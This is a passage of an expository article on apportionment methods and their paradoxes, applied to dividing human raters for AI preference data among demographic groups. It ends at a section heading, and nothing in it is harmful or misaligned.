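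Whether Huntington–Hill's 6 counts as a violation depends on whether the developer meant to guarantee every group a place. If so, the four small groups are entitled to four places, and the large group gets exactly the 6 that remain. The Congressional Research Service calls an entitlement recalculated in this way a "fair share". The calculation raises any group entitled to less than one place to exactly one, divides the remaining places among the other groups, and repeats if another group has fallen below one. If the developer picked the formula without intending a guarantee, the large group has lost more than two places by accident.

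Webster's method breaks the quota rule much less often. Balinski and Young (1979) report in *The Webster Method of Apportionment* that it is the only divisor method that always satisfies the rule with three groups, so it never breaks the rule for A, B and C, whatever the panel size. They also simulated 20,000 sets of state populations for a House of 435 seats and 50 states, with every state entitled to at least half a seat. Webster's method broke the rule in 37 of them, which is less than once in 5,000 years with a census every ten years.

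Demographic groups can be much more uneven in size than those simulated states. Suppose one group has 86% of the population and five others have 2.8% each. On a panel of 50, the large group is entitled to exactly 43 places and each small group to 1.4. Webster's method gives the large group 45 places and the others one each. Rounding each 1.4 down leaves two places unfilled. When the method scales up all the shares to fill them, the large group reaches 43.5 and then 44.5 before any small group reaches 1.5. Ethnic and religious statistics often show one dominant group and several small groups of similar size, so the simulated rate may be too low for panels of raters.

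Dropping divisor methods would avoid such cases but allow paradoxes instead. With four or more groups and enough places, no method can always satisfy the quota rule and also be population monotone, as the next section explains. Balinski and Young conclude that the quota rule should be given up, noting that it tolerates much larger relative errors for small groups than for large ones. The rule allows a group entitled to 1.4 places to get 2, which is 43% too many, but forbids giving 45 to a group entitled to 43, which is under 5% too many.

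### Which groups each method favors

Balinski and Young give an example in which all five divisor methods disagree. Six groups share 36 places and are entitled to about 9.99, 9.06, 7.18, 5.26, 3.32 and 1.19. Rounding each share to the nearest whole number fills 35 places. Jefferson's method gives the last place to the largest group, Webster's to the third largest, Huntington–Hill to the fourth, Dean's to the fifth and Adams's to the smallest.

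The same order holds in general, with the methods increasingly favoring small groups from Jefferson to Adams. *Inverse optimization for divisor methods of apportionment* (2026) explains that a method with lower rounding points rounds up more often, and rounding up makes a bigger relative difference to small groups because their quotients are small.

To call a method biased, and not just more generous to small groups than some other method, a researcher needs a fixed standard. Janson (2011), in *Asymptotic bias of some election methods*, uses the average difference between the seats a party receives and its exact entitlement. For Jefferson's method, this average is easy to work out. Rounding down costs each of the $m$ groups half a place on average, or $m/2$ places in total. Lowering the divisor hands those places back in proportion to population, so a group with population share $p_i$ gets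 $p_i m/2$ of them. Its average gain is therefore

$$\frac{m p_i - 1}{2}.$$

In the running example, Jefferson's method costs C 0.35 of a place on average and gives A and B an extra 0.175 each. Adams's method reverses the signs, and under Webster's method the average gains and losses are zero. The size of the panel doesn't change these averages, so they matter less on larger panels. C's loss is 9% of its entitlement on a panel of 40 and 2.4% on a panel of 145. The number of groups also affects the averages. If one group has 70% of the population and 30 others have 1% each, Jefferson's method gives the large group more than 10 extra places on average. Dividing the minority into finer categories would increase that gain.

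Balinski and Young also measured bias by comparing states in pairs and checking whether the smaller state received more seats per person than the larger one. An unbiased method should favor the smaller state about half the time. They applied the five methods to the 19 censuses from 1790 to 1970, leaving out states entitled to less than half a seat. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (2019) reports a similar measure for simulated elections.

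| Method | Smaller state favored, US censuses | Smaller party favored, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 77.2% | 87.6% |
| Dean | 56.6% | not reported |
| Huntington–Hill | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| Webster | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| Jefferson | 24.7% | 11.9% |

A developer who wants to favor neither large nor small groups can rule out Adams and Jefferson based on either set of figures. The choice between Webster and Huntington–Hill is much less clear from these figures.

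### Webster against Huntington–Hill

Huntington argued for the method by comparing states two at a time. An apportionment passes his test if moving a seat from one state to the other would not make them less unequal. Webster's method passes if inequality is measured as the difference in seats per person, and Dean's passes if it is measured as the difference in people per seat. Huntington objected that the choice of method then depends on whether one divides seats by people or people by seats. The percentage difference between two states is the same for either ratio, and Huntington–Hill is the method that passes when inequality is measured that way.

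The panel of 50 with one large group shows how the tests can conflict. Under Webster's method, the large group has 45 places against an entitlement of 43, a ratio of 1.05, while each small group has 1 against 1.4, a ratio of 0.71. Moving one place to a small group changes the large group's ratio to 1.02 and that small group's to 1.43. The difference between the ratios grows from 0.33 to 0.41, so Webster's method does not make the move. Huntington–Hill does, because the larger ratio falls from 1.47 times the smaller to 1.40 times. It then moves one more place, which leaves the large group with 43.

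Committees of the National Academy of Sciences endorsed Huntington–Hill in 1929 and 1948, partly because it is the middle one of the five divisor methods and so seemed neutral between large and small states. Congress adopted it in 1941, in a mostly party-line vote that moved one seat from Michigan to Arkansas. The 1983 article *Apportioning the United States House of Representatives* describes Congress as having discarded Webster's method "on fallacious grounds".

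Balinski and Young argue for Webster's method. They say that a method's position in the middle of a list proves nothing, since it depends on which other methods are listed, and they consider Huntington's preference for percentages a matter of taste. They also proved that Webster's is the only reasonable divisor method that is unbiased under their definition. That definition fixes the seats each state receives and assumes that all the populations that would round to those numbers are equally likely. Webster's is also the only divisor method under which moving a seat from one state to another can never bring both closer to their entitlements.

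Massachusetts used these arguments in court in 1991, when Webster's method would have given it another seat. The federal government replied that the evidence of bias depended on which states were left out. The Constitution guarantees every state a seat, so a state entitled to 0.8 of a seat gets more than its share under any method. Leaving out all states entitled to less than one seat, instead of less than half, changed the historical figures to 50.8% for Huntington–Hill and 47.4% for Webster, which made Huntington–Hill the more neutral method. Massachusetts answered that a state entitled to 0.9 of a seat at one census and 1.1 at the next gets one seat both times, which is fair on average, and that leaving out the first census hides this. The court upheld Huntington–Hill, and the Supreme Court did the same in 1992 in a separate case from Montana.

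The government's objection is reasonable where a guarantee exists, since it makes little sense to blame a rounding rule for an advantage that the law grants on purpose. A panel of raters has no such guarantee unless the developer adds one. Without one, if a group entitled to 0.1 of a place receives a whole place, the method has caused the excess, and a fair measure of bias should count it.

The choice between Webster and Huntington–Hill hardly matters for groups with more than a few places. Their rounding points differ by 0.086 between 1 and 2, but by only 0.004 between 29 and 30. With 2010 populations, switching from Huntington–Hill to Webster would have moved one of 435 seats, from Rhode Island to North Carolina. The methods differ most between 0 and 1, where Webster requires a group to reach half a place, while Huntington–Hill gives every group a place. A developer choosing between them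 is therefore mostly deciding whether every group should have a rater. The later section on precision covers the statistical justification for Huntington–Hill.

### Guaranteeing every group a rater

A developer can add a minimum to any divisor method by giving each group the larger of its minimum and its rounded quotient, then adjusting the divisor until the total equals the number of raters. France once guaranteed every department at least two deputies, but no longer does. The Adams, Dean and Huntington–Hill methods already give every group at least one rater, provided there are at least as many raters as groups.

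The minimum has little effect when there are few groups, but with many groups and a small panel it can outweigh population almost entirely. Suppose one group has 70% of the population and 30 groups have 1% each. On a panel of 40, the large group is entitled to 28 places and the others to 0.4 each. If every group is guaranteed one place, the small groups take 30 and the large group gets the remaining 10, so 70% of the population supplies a quarter of the raters.

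Removing the guarantee creates different problems. Webster's method gives the large group 35 places, or 87.5% of the panel, and leaves 25 of the small groups without a rater. Jefferson's method gives the large group all 40. The largest-remainder method gives it its proportional 28 and divides the other 12 by lottery among the 30 small groups. The small groups then have the right share collectively, but 18 of them have no rater. No rounding rule can give the large group 28 places and every small group a rater, because that would take 58 places on a panel of 40.

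Enlarging the panel solves the problem once the smallest group is entitled to a whole place. With these groups, that takes 100 raters, and every entitlement is then a whole number, so all the methods agree. Finer categories require much larger panels. The Belgian example in *Demographic Pluralism* had 29 groups, the smallest with less than 0.02% of the population, so the panel would need more than 5,000 raters for that group to be entitled to a place. On a panel of 40, guaranteeing each group one rater would fill 29 places regardless of population, and the smallest group's single rater would have more than 125 times the group's proportional share of influence.

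Huntington–Hill cannot guarantee every group a rater when there are more groups than places on the panel. Two genders, six age bands and five ethnic categories already make 60 combinations, too many for a team the size of InstructGPT's. Under the convention that Balinski and Young adopt for the method, the largest groups receive their first places first. On a panel of 40, each of the 40 largest groups would therefore get one rater, however large it was, and the other 20 would get none.

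With a minimum, as with base places, splitting a group can also give its members more places. Recoding one of the 1% groups as two groups of 0.5% gives its members a second guaranteed place, which comes from the large group.

One rater may be enough to raise an objection that nobody else on the panel would think of, but cannot show how opinion varies within a group. One rater also provides very little evidence of what the group thinks, so a developer who wants to learn that would do better to merge similar groups or recruit more people. Weighting can restore the groups' shares after a minimum has distorted them. On the panel of 40, each of the large group's ten raters would have to count seven times as much as a rater from a small group, so ten people would carry 70% of the influence.

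## What happens when the panel, the populations or the list of groups changes

A company that collects preference data for several years rarely uses the same panel twice. Its budget may grow, a new census may change the population figures, or it may start recruiting in another country. If the company divides panel places among groups by the largest-remainder method, each of these changes can cause a different paradox.

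### A larger budget

In the running example, rounding down the entitlements for a panel of 294 leaves one place unfilled, and group C gets it, for a total of 30. If the budget then allows 295 raters, the entitlements of A, B and C rise to 132.75, 132.75 and 29.5. Rounding down now leaves two places, which go to A and B because they have the largest fractions. C drops from 30 places to 29 even though the panel has grown, a result known as the Alabama paradox.

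Each extra rater adds 0.45 to the entitlements of both A and B but only 0.10 to C's, so the fractional parts of A's and B's entitlements can overtake C's, and C then loses a place. In the running example this happens twice in every 20 steps, starting with the steps from 5 raters to 6 and from 14 to 15. For example, C falls from 15 places to 14 when the panel grows from 145 raters to 146. C regains the place as soon as one more rater joins. Over 20 steps C gains four places and loses two, and the net gain of two matches its entitlement.

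C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the US Census Office, found the paradox after the 1880 census while calculating apportionments for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama received 8 seats in a House of 299 and 7 in a House of 300. In a letter to Congress, quoted in *Fairness in Apportionment* (Young, 2004), Seaton described the result as "conclusive proof that the process employed in obtaining it is defective".

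Congress kept the method for another two decades and enlarged the House after each census, which hid the problem. In 1901 a table of House sizes from 350 to 400 made it hard to ignore. Maine had three seats at every size up to 382 and four at every larger size except 386, 389 and 390, where it dropped back to three. John Littlefield, one of its representatives, said, "God help the State of Maine when mathematics reach for her". Colorado had three seats at every size except 357, where it had two. According to Caulfield's *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress*, the chair of the House committee on the census, who disliked Colorado's Populists, proposed a House of 357. Congress rejected the proposal, chose 386 seats so that no state would lose one, and switched to Webster's method.

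How often the paradox occurs depends on the groups' shares. Janson and Linusson (2011), in *The probability of the Alabama paradox*, fix the shares and calculate how often adding one place costs a group a place, over a long run of panel sizes. With three groups, only the smallest can lose. If the shares are $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3$ and no simple whole-number relation connects them, the frequency is

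$$\frac{1}{3}(p_1-p_3)(p_2-p_3).$$

The paradox's average rate over all possible shares is 1 in 36. A 1992 article gave 1 in 12, an error that McCune (2026) traces and corrects in *A Geometric View of Some Apportionment Paradoxes, Revisited*. For shares close to those of the running example, the formula gives about 4%. For exactly 45%, 45% and 10%, the rate is 2 in 20, because A and B are the same size and their fractions overtake C's at the same moment. With shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, the paradox never occurs.

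Losses are more common when there are more groups. The two largest groups are still safe, and the smallest are most at risk. Janson and Linusson find that with many groups of random sizes, there is about one loss for every eight places added. A developer who divides raters into dozens of demographic cells can therefore expect some cell to lose a place quite often as the panel grows.

Few companies add raters one at a time, though, and larger increases are less likely to take a place from a group. For a panel of ten and three groups of random sizes, McCune calculates that the chance of a group losing a place is 2.6% when one place is added, 1.1% for two places and 0.4% for four. In the running example, C never loses a place when the panel grows by two or more. McCune also shows that, with three groups, no group can lose a place if the panel at least doubles, but one can if the panel nearly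 doubles. For example, if two groups each have 48.45% of the population and the third has 3.1%, a panel of 11 splits 5, 5 and 1, while a panel of 20 splits 10, 10 and 0, so the smallest group loses its only rater.

### A new census

The population paradox can occur on a panel of fixed size. The invented example below divides a panel of 100 among three groups, D, E and F, before and after a census. Populations are in thousands.

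| Group | Old population | Entitlement | Places | New population | Entitlement | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 657 | 65.70 | 66 | 660 | 65.35 | 65 |
| E | 237 | 23.70 | 24 | 245 | 24.26 | 24 |
| F | 106 | 10.60 | 10 | 105 | 10.40 | 11 |

D has grown and F has shrunk, yet D loses a place and F gains one. The total population grew by 1%, faster than D, so D's share fell slightly. Because D is large, this takes 0.35 off its entitlement, while F loses only 0.20. The fractional part of F's entitlement is now larger than D's, so F gets the one leftover place.

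A group could lose raters after its population figure goes up, even if the population itself hasn't changed. This could happen when a developer replaces an old census with a newer estimate or revises its figures on who uses the product.

In the best-known case, Virginia grew by 19,767 people (1.07%) between 1900 and 1901 and Maine by 4,649 (0.67%), according to *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022). The largest-remainder method would still have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine. Because both states were growing, this is a broader version of the paradox, in which a seat passes from a faster-growing state to a slower-growing one.

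Young gives the example of North Dakota, the only state losing population in the 1960s. If Congress had used the largest-remainder method in both 1960 and 1961, North Dakota would have taken a seat from Pennsylvania, although Pennsylvania was growing. Because Pennsylvania was growing more slowly than the country, its entitlement would have fallen from 27.576 to 27.350, while North Dakota's would have fallen only from 1.541 to 1.519.

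### A new country or category

Suppose a developer recruits 100 raters from two countries, with target populations of 10,450 and 89,550. The entitlements are 10.45 and 89.55, so the countries get 10 and 90 places. The developer then adds a third country of 5,250 people. At the existing rate of one rater per 1,000 people, it is entitled to about five places, so the developer enlarges the panel to 105.

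The entitlements are now about 10.43, 89.34 and 5.24, and the places are 11, 89 and 5. The new country has the five places set aside for it, but one place has moved from the larger of the older countries to the smaller, which is the new-states paradox. The new country's entitlement exceeds five by 0.24, and this excess comes out of the older countries' entitlements in proportion to their size. Nearly all of it comes from the larger one, whose fractional part drops below the smaller one's.

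Adding a demographic category can also move places between existing groups if its members were not in the earlier targets. For example, Kirk and colleagues left out non-binary participants when they rebalanced PRISM. If a developer later found a population figure for them and added places to match, the largest-remainder method could move a place from one age group of men to another.

Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and received five seats, which raised the House from 386 members to 391. Congress had already switched to Webster's method, but under the old method New York would have lost a seat to Maine. Szpiro's *Brand new state, Brand new state* lists Oklahoma's entitlement as 5.175 seats. New York's entitlement fell from 37.606 to 37.589 and Maine's from 3.595 to 3.594, which reversed the order of their fractional parts.

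### Why divisor methods avoid all three

Under a divisor method, changes elsewhere can affect a group only through the common divisor. Let the divisor be $x$ before the change and $x'$ afterward, and let group $i$'s population go from $p_i$ to $p_i'$. The group can lose a place only if its quotient falls, which means $p_i'/x' < p_i/x$. Group $j$ can gain a place only if its quotient rises. If both happen at once, then

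$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} < \frac{x'}{x} < \frac{p_j'}{p_j}.$$

So a place can move from $i$ to $j$ only if $j$ grew faster than $i$, or shrank more slowly. Virginia cannot lose a seat to Maine under any divisor method. When a country joins, the existing groups' populations stay the same, so both outer ratios equal 1 and no place can move between them. When only the panel grows, the developer just adds places to the end of the priority list, so no group loses one. A fresh lottery could move a place between tied groups, but a developer can prevent this by keeping the result of the earlier draw.

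Under Webster's method, a divisor of 10.05 works for both censuses in the example above. D, E and F get 65, 24 and 11 places at first, then 66, 24 and 10, so the growing group, D, takes a place from the shrinking group, F. In the example with a third country, a divisor of 1,000 works before and after that country joins. The original two keep their 10 and 90 places, and the new one gets 5.

### The conflict with the quota rule

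Divisor methods avoid the paradoxes but can break the quota rule, and the largest-remainder method does the reverse. The Balinski–Young theorem shows that no method can both avoid the paradoxes and always satisfy the quota rule. *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (Cembrano, Correa and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the main step, which is that divisor methods are the only population-monotone methods under basic conditions, such as treating groups the same whatever their names, and that none of them always satisfies the quota rule.

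The theorem states that the quota rule conflicts with population monotonicity. Several methods satisfy both the quota rule and house monotonicity, which is a weaker property. Other authors sometimes misstate the theorem. For example, the abstract of *Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations* states that the quota rule conflicts with house monotonicity.

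Gölz and colleagues prove the theorem without requiring equal treatment of groups. Their short proof starts with the panel of ten on which Webster, Jefferson and Huntington–Hill gave such different results, and compares that panel's population with two others. The table gives each group's population, with its entitlement in brackets.

| | Large group | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
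| Starting point | 824 (8.24) | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.44) |
| Group 5 grows | 824 (6.99) | 44 (0.37) | 44 (0.37) | 44 (0.37) | 222 (1.88) |
| Groups 2 and 3 shrink | 824 (9.02) | 1 (0.01) | 1 (0.01) | 44 (0.48) | 44 (0.48) |

At the starting point, the quota rule allows the large group either 8 or 9 places.

Suppose the large group gets 9 places. The remaining place goes to one of the small groups, labeled group 5 in the proof. Now group 5 grows to 222. The quota rule allows the large group at most 7 places and group 5 at most 2, so at least one place must go to group 2, 3 or 4. That group had no places before, and the large group has lost at least two, though neither group's population has changed. A population-monotone rule forbids this, because a place may not pass between two groups that have both stayed the same size.

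Suppose instead that the large group gets 8. Two small groups, labelled 4 and 5, get a place each. Now groups 2 and 3 shrink to one person each. The quota rule requires the large group to have at least 9 places, which leaves at most one for everyone else, so group 4 or group 5 loses its place. The large group has gained one, and again neither group's population has changed.

Both choices lead to a violation, so no rule can satisfy the two properties. In the proof, which groups change depends on how the rule divided the first panel, so the result holds even for rules that favor particular groups. Older proofs assumed that a larger group never gets fewer places than a smaller one. Gölz and colleagues wanted to drop that assumption because they were studying lotteries, in which a single draw may reasonably give a smaller group more places. Their proof keeps the panel at ten raters throughout,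 so fixing the panel's size does not remove the conflict.

Webster's method breaks the quota rule here. When group 5 grows, the large group drops from 9 places to 8 and group 5 gets the other 2. No unchanged group gains a place, but the large group has 8 places when it is entitled to 6.99.

### Four groups

Webster's method avoids the conflict when there are only three groups. Gölz and colleagues settled the case of five groups, leaving only the case of four open. In August 2026, Varshney proved that no deterministic rule satisfies both properties with four groups, even if it treats some groups differently from others.

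The proof repeatedly applies the principle that a place may not move between two groups whose populations are the same in both situations. It begins with three groups of size 1 and one of size 6, sharing three places. The large group is entitled to two places and each small group to a third of a place. One small group, labelled group 1, gets the last place.

The proof then uses three panels of eight places. Each panel has three groups of size 1 and one of size 9, with a different group having size 9 each time. The small groups are entitled to two-thirds of a place each, so two of the three get one. Group 1 must be among them, because otherwise its place would have passed to another group of unchanged size. That leaves two possible divisions on each panel, represented by the bits $x$, $y$ and $z$. For example, $x$ is 0 if group 2 gets the other place on the first panel and 1 if group 3 gets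 it.

Next, the proof copies each bit to a panel of five. To copy $x$, it takes populations of 2, 1, 1 and 6. Groups 2 and 3 are each entitled to half a place, so one of them gets the whole place. Both still have a population of 1, so the place must go to the same group as before. The proof copies the other two bits in the same way.

Six panels of ten places then connect the bits. One of them has populations of 2, 1, 6 and 9, and the quota rule leaves one place for group 1, 2 or 3. If $x = 1$, group 2 cannot have it. Group 2 had nothing on the panel that defined $x$, where group 4 had six places, and it would now be gaining a place while group 4 dropped to five, with both populations unchanged. If $y = 0$, group 2 must have the place, because it already had one on the panel that copied $y$ and would otherwise lose it to group 1 or group 3. The rule cannot both give group 2 the place and withhold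 it, so $x = 1$ forces $y = 1$. The other five panels supply similar implications, and together they require

$$x = y, \qquad y = z, \qquad z = 1 - x.$$

The first two equations make $x$ and $z$ equal and the third makes them different, so no such rule exists.

Varshney gives three limits on the result. The proof compares panels of 3, 5, 8 and 10 places, so the question is still open for four groups and a fixed panel size unless one adds further assumptions about the rule. The proof also allows groups to receive no places, so it does not directly cover a developer who guarantees every group a rater. Finally, it shows that a violation must occur somewhere, but not how often real populations would produce one.

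Guaranteeing every group a place can also make Webster's method, which is otherwise safe for three groups, break the quota rule. Suppose three groups' entitlements on a panel of ten are 0.01, 1.94 and 8.05. Webster's method gives them 0, 2 and 8 places. If every group must have a rater, it gives them 1, 2 and 7, which leaves the largest group more than a full place short. *Probability of Quota Violations* calculates that when one of three groups is tiny compared with the others, Webster's method with a guaranteed place breaks the quota rule about 19% of the time on large panels, measured against the original entitlements.

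### Keeping the quota rule as the panel grows

A developer who expects the panel to grow but the populations to stay the same does not need population monotonicity. In the 1970s, Balinski and Young devised the quota method, which is house monotone and always satisfies the quota rule. It assigns places one at a time in Jefferson's order of priority, but skips any group that would exceed its rounded-up entitlement if it received the next place.

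The quota method can still produce the population paradox, which is why its inventors rejected it, as the American Mathematical Society explains. It is also biased against small groups, as is the Jefferson method on which it builds.

Other methods have the same two properties. Balinski and Young (1977), in *Quotatone Apportionment Methods*, and the mathematician Jonathan Still independently described all of them. Each new place must go to a group that would still be at or below its rounded-up entitlement after receiving it. The method must also check, for each future panel size, how many more places groups will need to reach their rounded-down entitlements. For example, if the panel will have three more places by then and groups will need all three, the next place must go to one of those groups. Cembrano and colleagues represent the same set of methods as flows through a network, which lets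 a computer search them efficiently.

A panel can satisfy the quota rule and still be impossible to extend, so developers need to look ahead. Gölz and colleagues give an example with four groups of sizes 1, 2, 1 and 2. On a panel of two, every group is entitled to less than one place, so the two smaller groups can take both places without breaking the rule. On a panel of three, each larger group is entitled to exactly one place. Only one place has been added, so the developer must either break the quota rule or dismiss somebody. A pilot study that took the first suitable volunteers could easily begin with such a panel.

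| Method | Satisfies the quota rule | Avoids the Alabama paradox | Avoids the population paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest remainder | Yes | No | No |
| Quota method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Webster | With up to three groups | Yes | Yes |
| Other divisor methods | Not always | Yes | Yes |

### Whether it matters when raters do not bargain

The paradoxes caused trouble in Congress partly because each seat had an occupant who wanted to keep it. Gölz and colleagues describe how states and parties fought over the method, the size of the House and the census figures to gain an advantage. Raters have no comparable stake, since most never learn how many places their group has, and a group that loses a place usually has one fewer person hired in the next round.

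Some of the political problems could still arise, because whoever chooses the panel size can affect the division. Group C gets 15 of 145 places (10.3%) but 14 of 146 (9.6%). A developer could compare several sizes and pick one that gives the result they prefer, as the committee chair tried to do with Colorado. A house-monotone method limits this, because it never gives a group fewer raters when the panel grows. Choosing the size before calculating the division also works and takes no extra work.

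Gölz and colleagues also raise a concern about groups that supply their own population figures. Under a method that allows the population paradox, a state might gain by underreporting its population and correcting the figure later if the correction would help it. This matters little to a company that takes its figures from a census. It would matter more if several countries paid for a shared dataset and each reported how many people it represented.

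For most panels, the practical harm is small. Going from 15 raters to 14 makes an estimate of a group's opinion only about 3.5% less precise. The harm is much greater when a group goes from one rater to none, as in McCune's example, because the panel then contains no evidence about that group. A group is most likely to lose its only rater when a developer uses many fine categories, which is also when the Alabama paradox is most common.

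If raters are an authority, a developer would have to explain a breach of the quota rule, just as it would have to explain a paradox. The breach may be easier to explain, because Webster's method, which can cause it, applies the same divisor to every group.

### Data collected in stages

In staged collection, unlike in a census, the earlier raters' work already exists. A legislature can replace its old apportionment with a new one, but a company that has paid 30 raters from group C has no good reason to delete one rater's data because the budget grew. When the panel goes from 294 to 295, the largest-remainder method adds one rater each from A and B and removes one from C. The company can instead keep all 30 and hire one person from A or B. The result, 133, 132 and 30, still satisfies the quota rule.

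A divisor method avoids this problem as long as the populations stay the same, because each stage continues down the same priority list. A new census can still reduce the number of places a group deserves. In that case, the company can treat each group's current raters as its guaranteed minimum and divide only the new places. Groups above their new entitlements receive no more raters until the others have caught up.

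Dividing each batch separately is a bigger risk. Suppose the company in the running example recruits 12 new raters at a time. C is entitled to 1.2 places in each batch but gets only one, so after 14 batches it has 14 of the 168 raters instead of the 16.8 it is entitled to. With batches of 4, C is entitled to 0.4 of a place each time and never gets a rater. With batches of 14, it gets two each time, or 14.3% of the total. No group loses a place, so none of the three paradoxes has occurred, but the errors are larger than any of the paradoxes would cause in this example.

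Switching to a divisor method does not fix this. Webster's method gives C the same numbers for batches of 4 and 12. Huntington–Hill gives C one rater in every batch of 4, which is 25% of the total. The errors build up because the company restarts the calculation for each batch without accounting for earlier rounding. Gölz and colleagues note the same problem in parliaments, where a state entitled to 1.5 seats could receive one seat at every census and never get the other half.

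The remedy is to base each division on the running total. One simple way to do this comes from an election law that the logician Gottlob Frege proposed around 1918. Frege wanted votes for losing candidates to carry over to the next election, so that minorities would eventually win. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* turns a modified version into an apportionment method. Each time a place becomes available, every group's score rises by its population share. The group with the highest score gets the place, and its score drops by 1. A group's score is therefore always the number of places it is owed so far minus the number it has received.

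In the running example, this method gives C the fifth and fourteenth places, and C keeps them as the panel grows. The method is house monotone, never gives a group more than its rounded-up entitlement, and satisfies the full quota rule when there are no more than three groups. It can produce the population paradox. It also works when shares change between rounds, because each group's score adds up the shares that applied in each round. A company that updates its census figures halfway through can continue from the existing scores without recalculating the earlier batches.

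## Dividing raters for statistical precision

The methods so far start from the number of places each group is owed. A survey statistician starts from the error in an estimate and puts raters where they reduce it most. This approach suits a developer who treats raters as evidence about what a population thinks. It can give a group many more or fewer raters than its population share, and it provides the statistical case for the Huntington–Hill method.

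### Neyman allocation

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a population's average rating of a response. Group $g$ has population share $W_g$, and the developer draws $n_g$ of its members at random. The developer averages the ratings within each group, then weights each group's average by $W_g$. If $S_g$ is the spread (standard deviation) of ratings within group $g$, the variance of the estimate is

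$$V = \sum_g \frac{W_g^2 S_g^2}{n_g}.$$

Now suppose for a moment that places can be fractions. Adding a small amount to $n_g$ lowers $V$ at the rate $W_g^2S_g^2/n_g^2$. At the best division this rate must be the same for every group, because otherwise moving a sliver of a place to the group with the higher rate would help. So $W_gS_g/n_g$ is also the same for every group, which gives

$$n_g = n\,\frac{W_g S_g}{\sum_j W_j S_j}.$$

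Neyman allocation assigns more raters to a group the larger it is and the more its members disagree with one another. If ratings vary equally within every group, each group's share of raters is proportional to its size. The method is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934, although Alexander Chuprov had found it in 1923.

A minority whose members mostly agree therefore loses raters. In the earlier example, where 80% of A, 40% of B and 10% of C prefer response X, the spreads are 0.40, 0.49 and 0.30, since a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ has spread $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Neyman allocation gives C 7% of the places, although it has 10% of the population. C keeps its influence only if the developer weights its average by 10%. Training on the raw ratings would give C 7% of the weight, so an allocation chosen for precision would also reduce its influence.

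The formula also accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between people who sign up to rate AI responses and the rest of their demographic group.

### Wright's exact solution

Neyman's formula rarely gives whole numbers. Wright (2012), in *The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions*, solved the whole-number problem by working out the value of one more rater. Since

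$$\frac{1}{n_g} - \frac{1}{n_g+1} = \frac{1}{n_g(n_g+1)},$$

an extra rater in group $g$ lowers the variance by $W_g^2S_g^2/(n_g(n_g+1))$. The developer gives every group one rater, then repeatedly adds a rater to the group with the highest value of

$$\frac{W_g S_g}{\sqrt{n_g(n_g+1)}},$$

which is the square root of that reduction and so ranks the groups in the same order. Choosing the best next step does not always lead to the best final result, but it does here. Each group's reductions shrink with every rater it receives, so the procedure always collects the largest reductions available.

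When the groups have equal spreads, these are the priority values the Census Bureau uses to assign House seats. Wright, who worked at the bureau, called the equivalence "surprising though obvious". Statisticians and apportionment theorists had separately been solving the same problem for decades.

Wright shows in *Lagrange's Identity and Congressional Apportionment* that Huntington–Hill minimizes $\sum p_i^2/a_i$ and Webster's method minimizes $\sum a_i^2/p_i$, where $p_i$ is a group's population and $a_i$ is its number of places. The first sum is smallest when the number of people each rater represents varies as little as possible among raters, and the second when the number of places per person varies as little as possible among people. A developer who will weight the groups back to their population shares therefore has a reason to use Huntington–Hill, while one who will pool the ratings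 unweighted has a reason to use Webster.

Rounding Neyman's figures by the largest-remainder method can miss the division with the lowest variance. *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation* (Wright, 2014) gives an example in which three groups are due 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64 of ten places. The first two groups have the largest fractions, so the method gives 5, 4 and 1. The best division, 4, 4 and 2, has a variance about 2.5% lower.

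The same procedure can handle a minimum and maximum for each group if the developer starts every group at its minimum and skips any group that has reached its maximum. When Wright requires at least three places for the third group in this example, the best division becomes 4, 3 and 3. The variance is then about 7% above the unrestricted minimum, according to output in *allocation* (Raim, 2025), a guide to software that implements these methods. The software can also add raters until the variance reaches a target, which suits a developer who knows the precision needed but not the budget.

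### Paradoxes and the quota rule

Wright's procedure is a divisor method with $W_gS_g$ in place of population. It is therefore house monotone, like every divisor method.

Suppose ratings in group C of the running example are twice as spread out as those in A and B. The products $W_gS_g$ are then in the ratio 0.45 to 0.45 to 0.20, and C's share of the places rises from 10% to 18.2%. C gets its second rater when the eighth place is assigned, instead of the fourteenth as with equal spreads.

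On a panel of 140, Neyman allocation gives groups A, B and C about 57.27, 57.27 and 25.45 raters. The largest-remainder method rounds these to 57, 57 and 26. On a panel of 141, it gives 58, 58 and 25, so enlarging the panel causes C to lose a rater. Wright's procedure leaves C with 26 and gives the new place to A or B.

Common software may reintroduce the paradox. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a widely used sampling program, describes calculating Neyman's figures and then rounding them in order of their fractional parts until the total is right, which is in effect the largest-remainder method. On the panel of 141, however, the two divisions differ in variance by less than 0.01%. The blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* recommends the exact method but concedes that it makes no real difference in practice.

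The rounding problem arises in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which tests ways of combining human labels with language models' predictions. For one dataset, it divides the labels among 20 strata (groups) by largest remainder, with at least two labels each, and builds nested budgets of 100, 200, 400 and 450. Nesting fails if a stratum's number of labels falls as the budget grows. Under any method that satisfies the quota rule, a stratum cannot lose labels if its entitlement rises by at least one. Going from 400 labels to 450 adds at least one to the entitlement of every stratum entitled to eight or more, so only smaller strata are at risk.

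The most precise division can break the quota rule even when every group is entitled to more than one place. Suppose one group has 85.5% of the population, ten others have 1.45% each, and ratings vary equally within every group. On a panel of 100, the quota rule requires at least 85 places for the large group. Wright's procedure gives it 83, with two places for seven of the small groups and one for the other three. A second rater halves a small group's contribution to the variance, which lowers the total slightly more than an 84th rater in the large group would. Statistically, this is not a fault, since the weights restore each group's influence.

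When the developer updates the spreads, a growing group can lose a place to a shrinking one because the growing group's members have come to agree more. The method is working as intended, since the growing group's product $W_gS_g$ has fallen, but the change would look like a population paradox to anyone who saw only the census figures.

### Estimating an average or comparing groups

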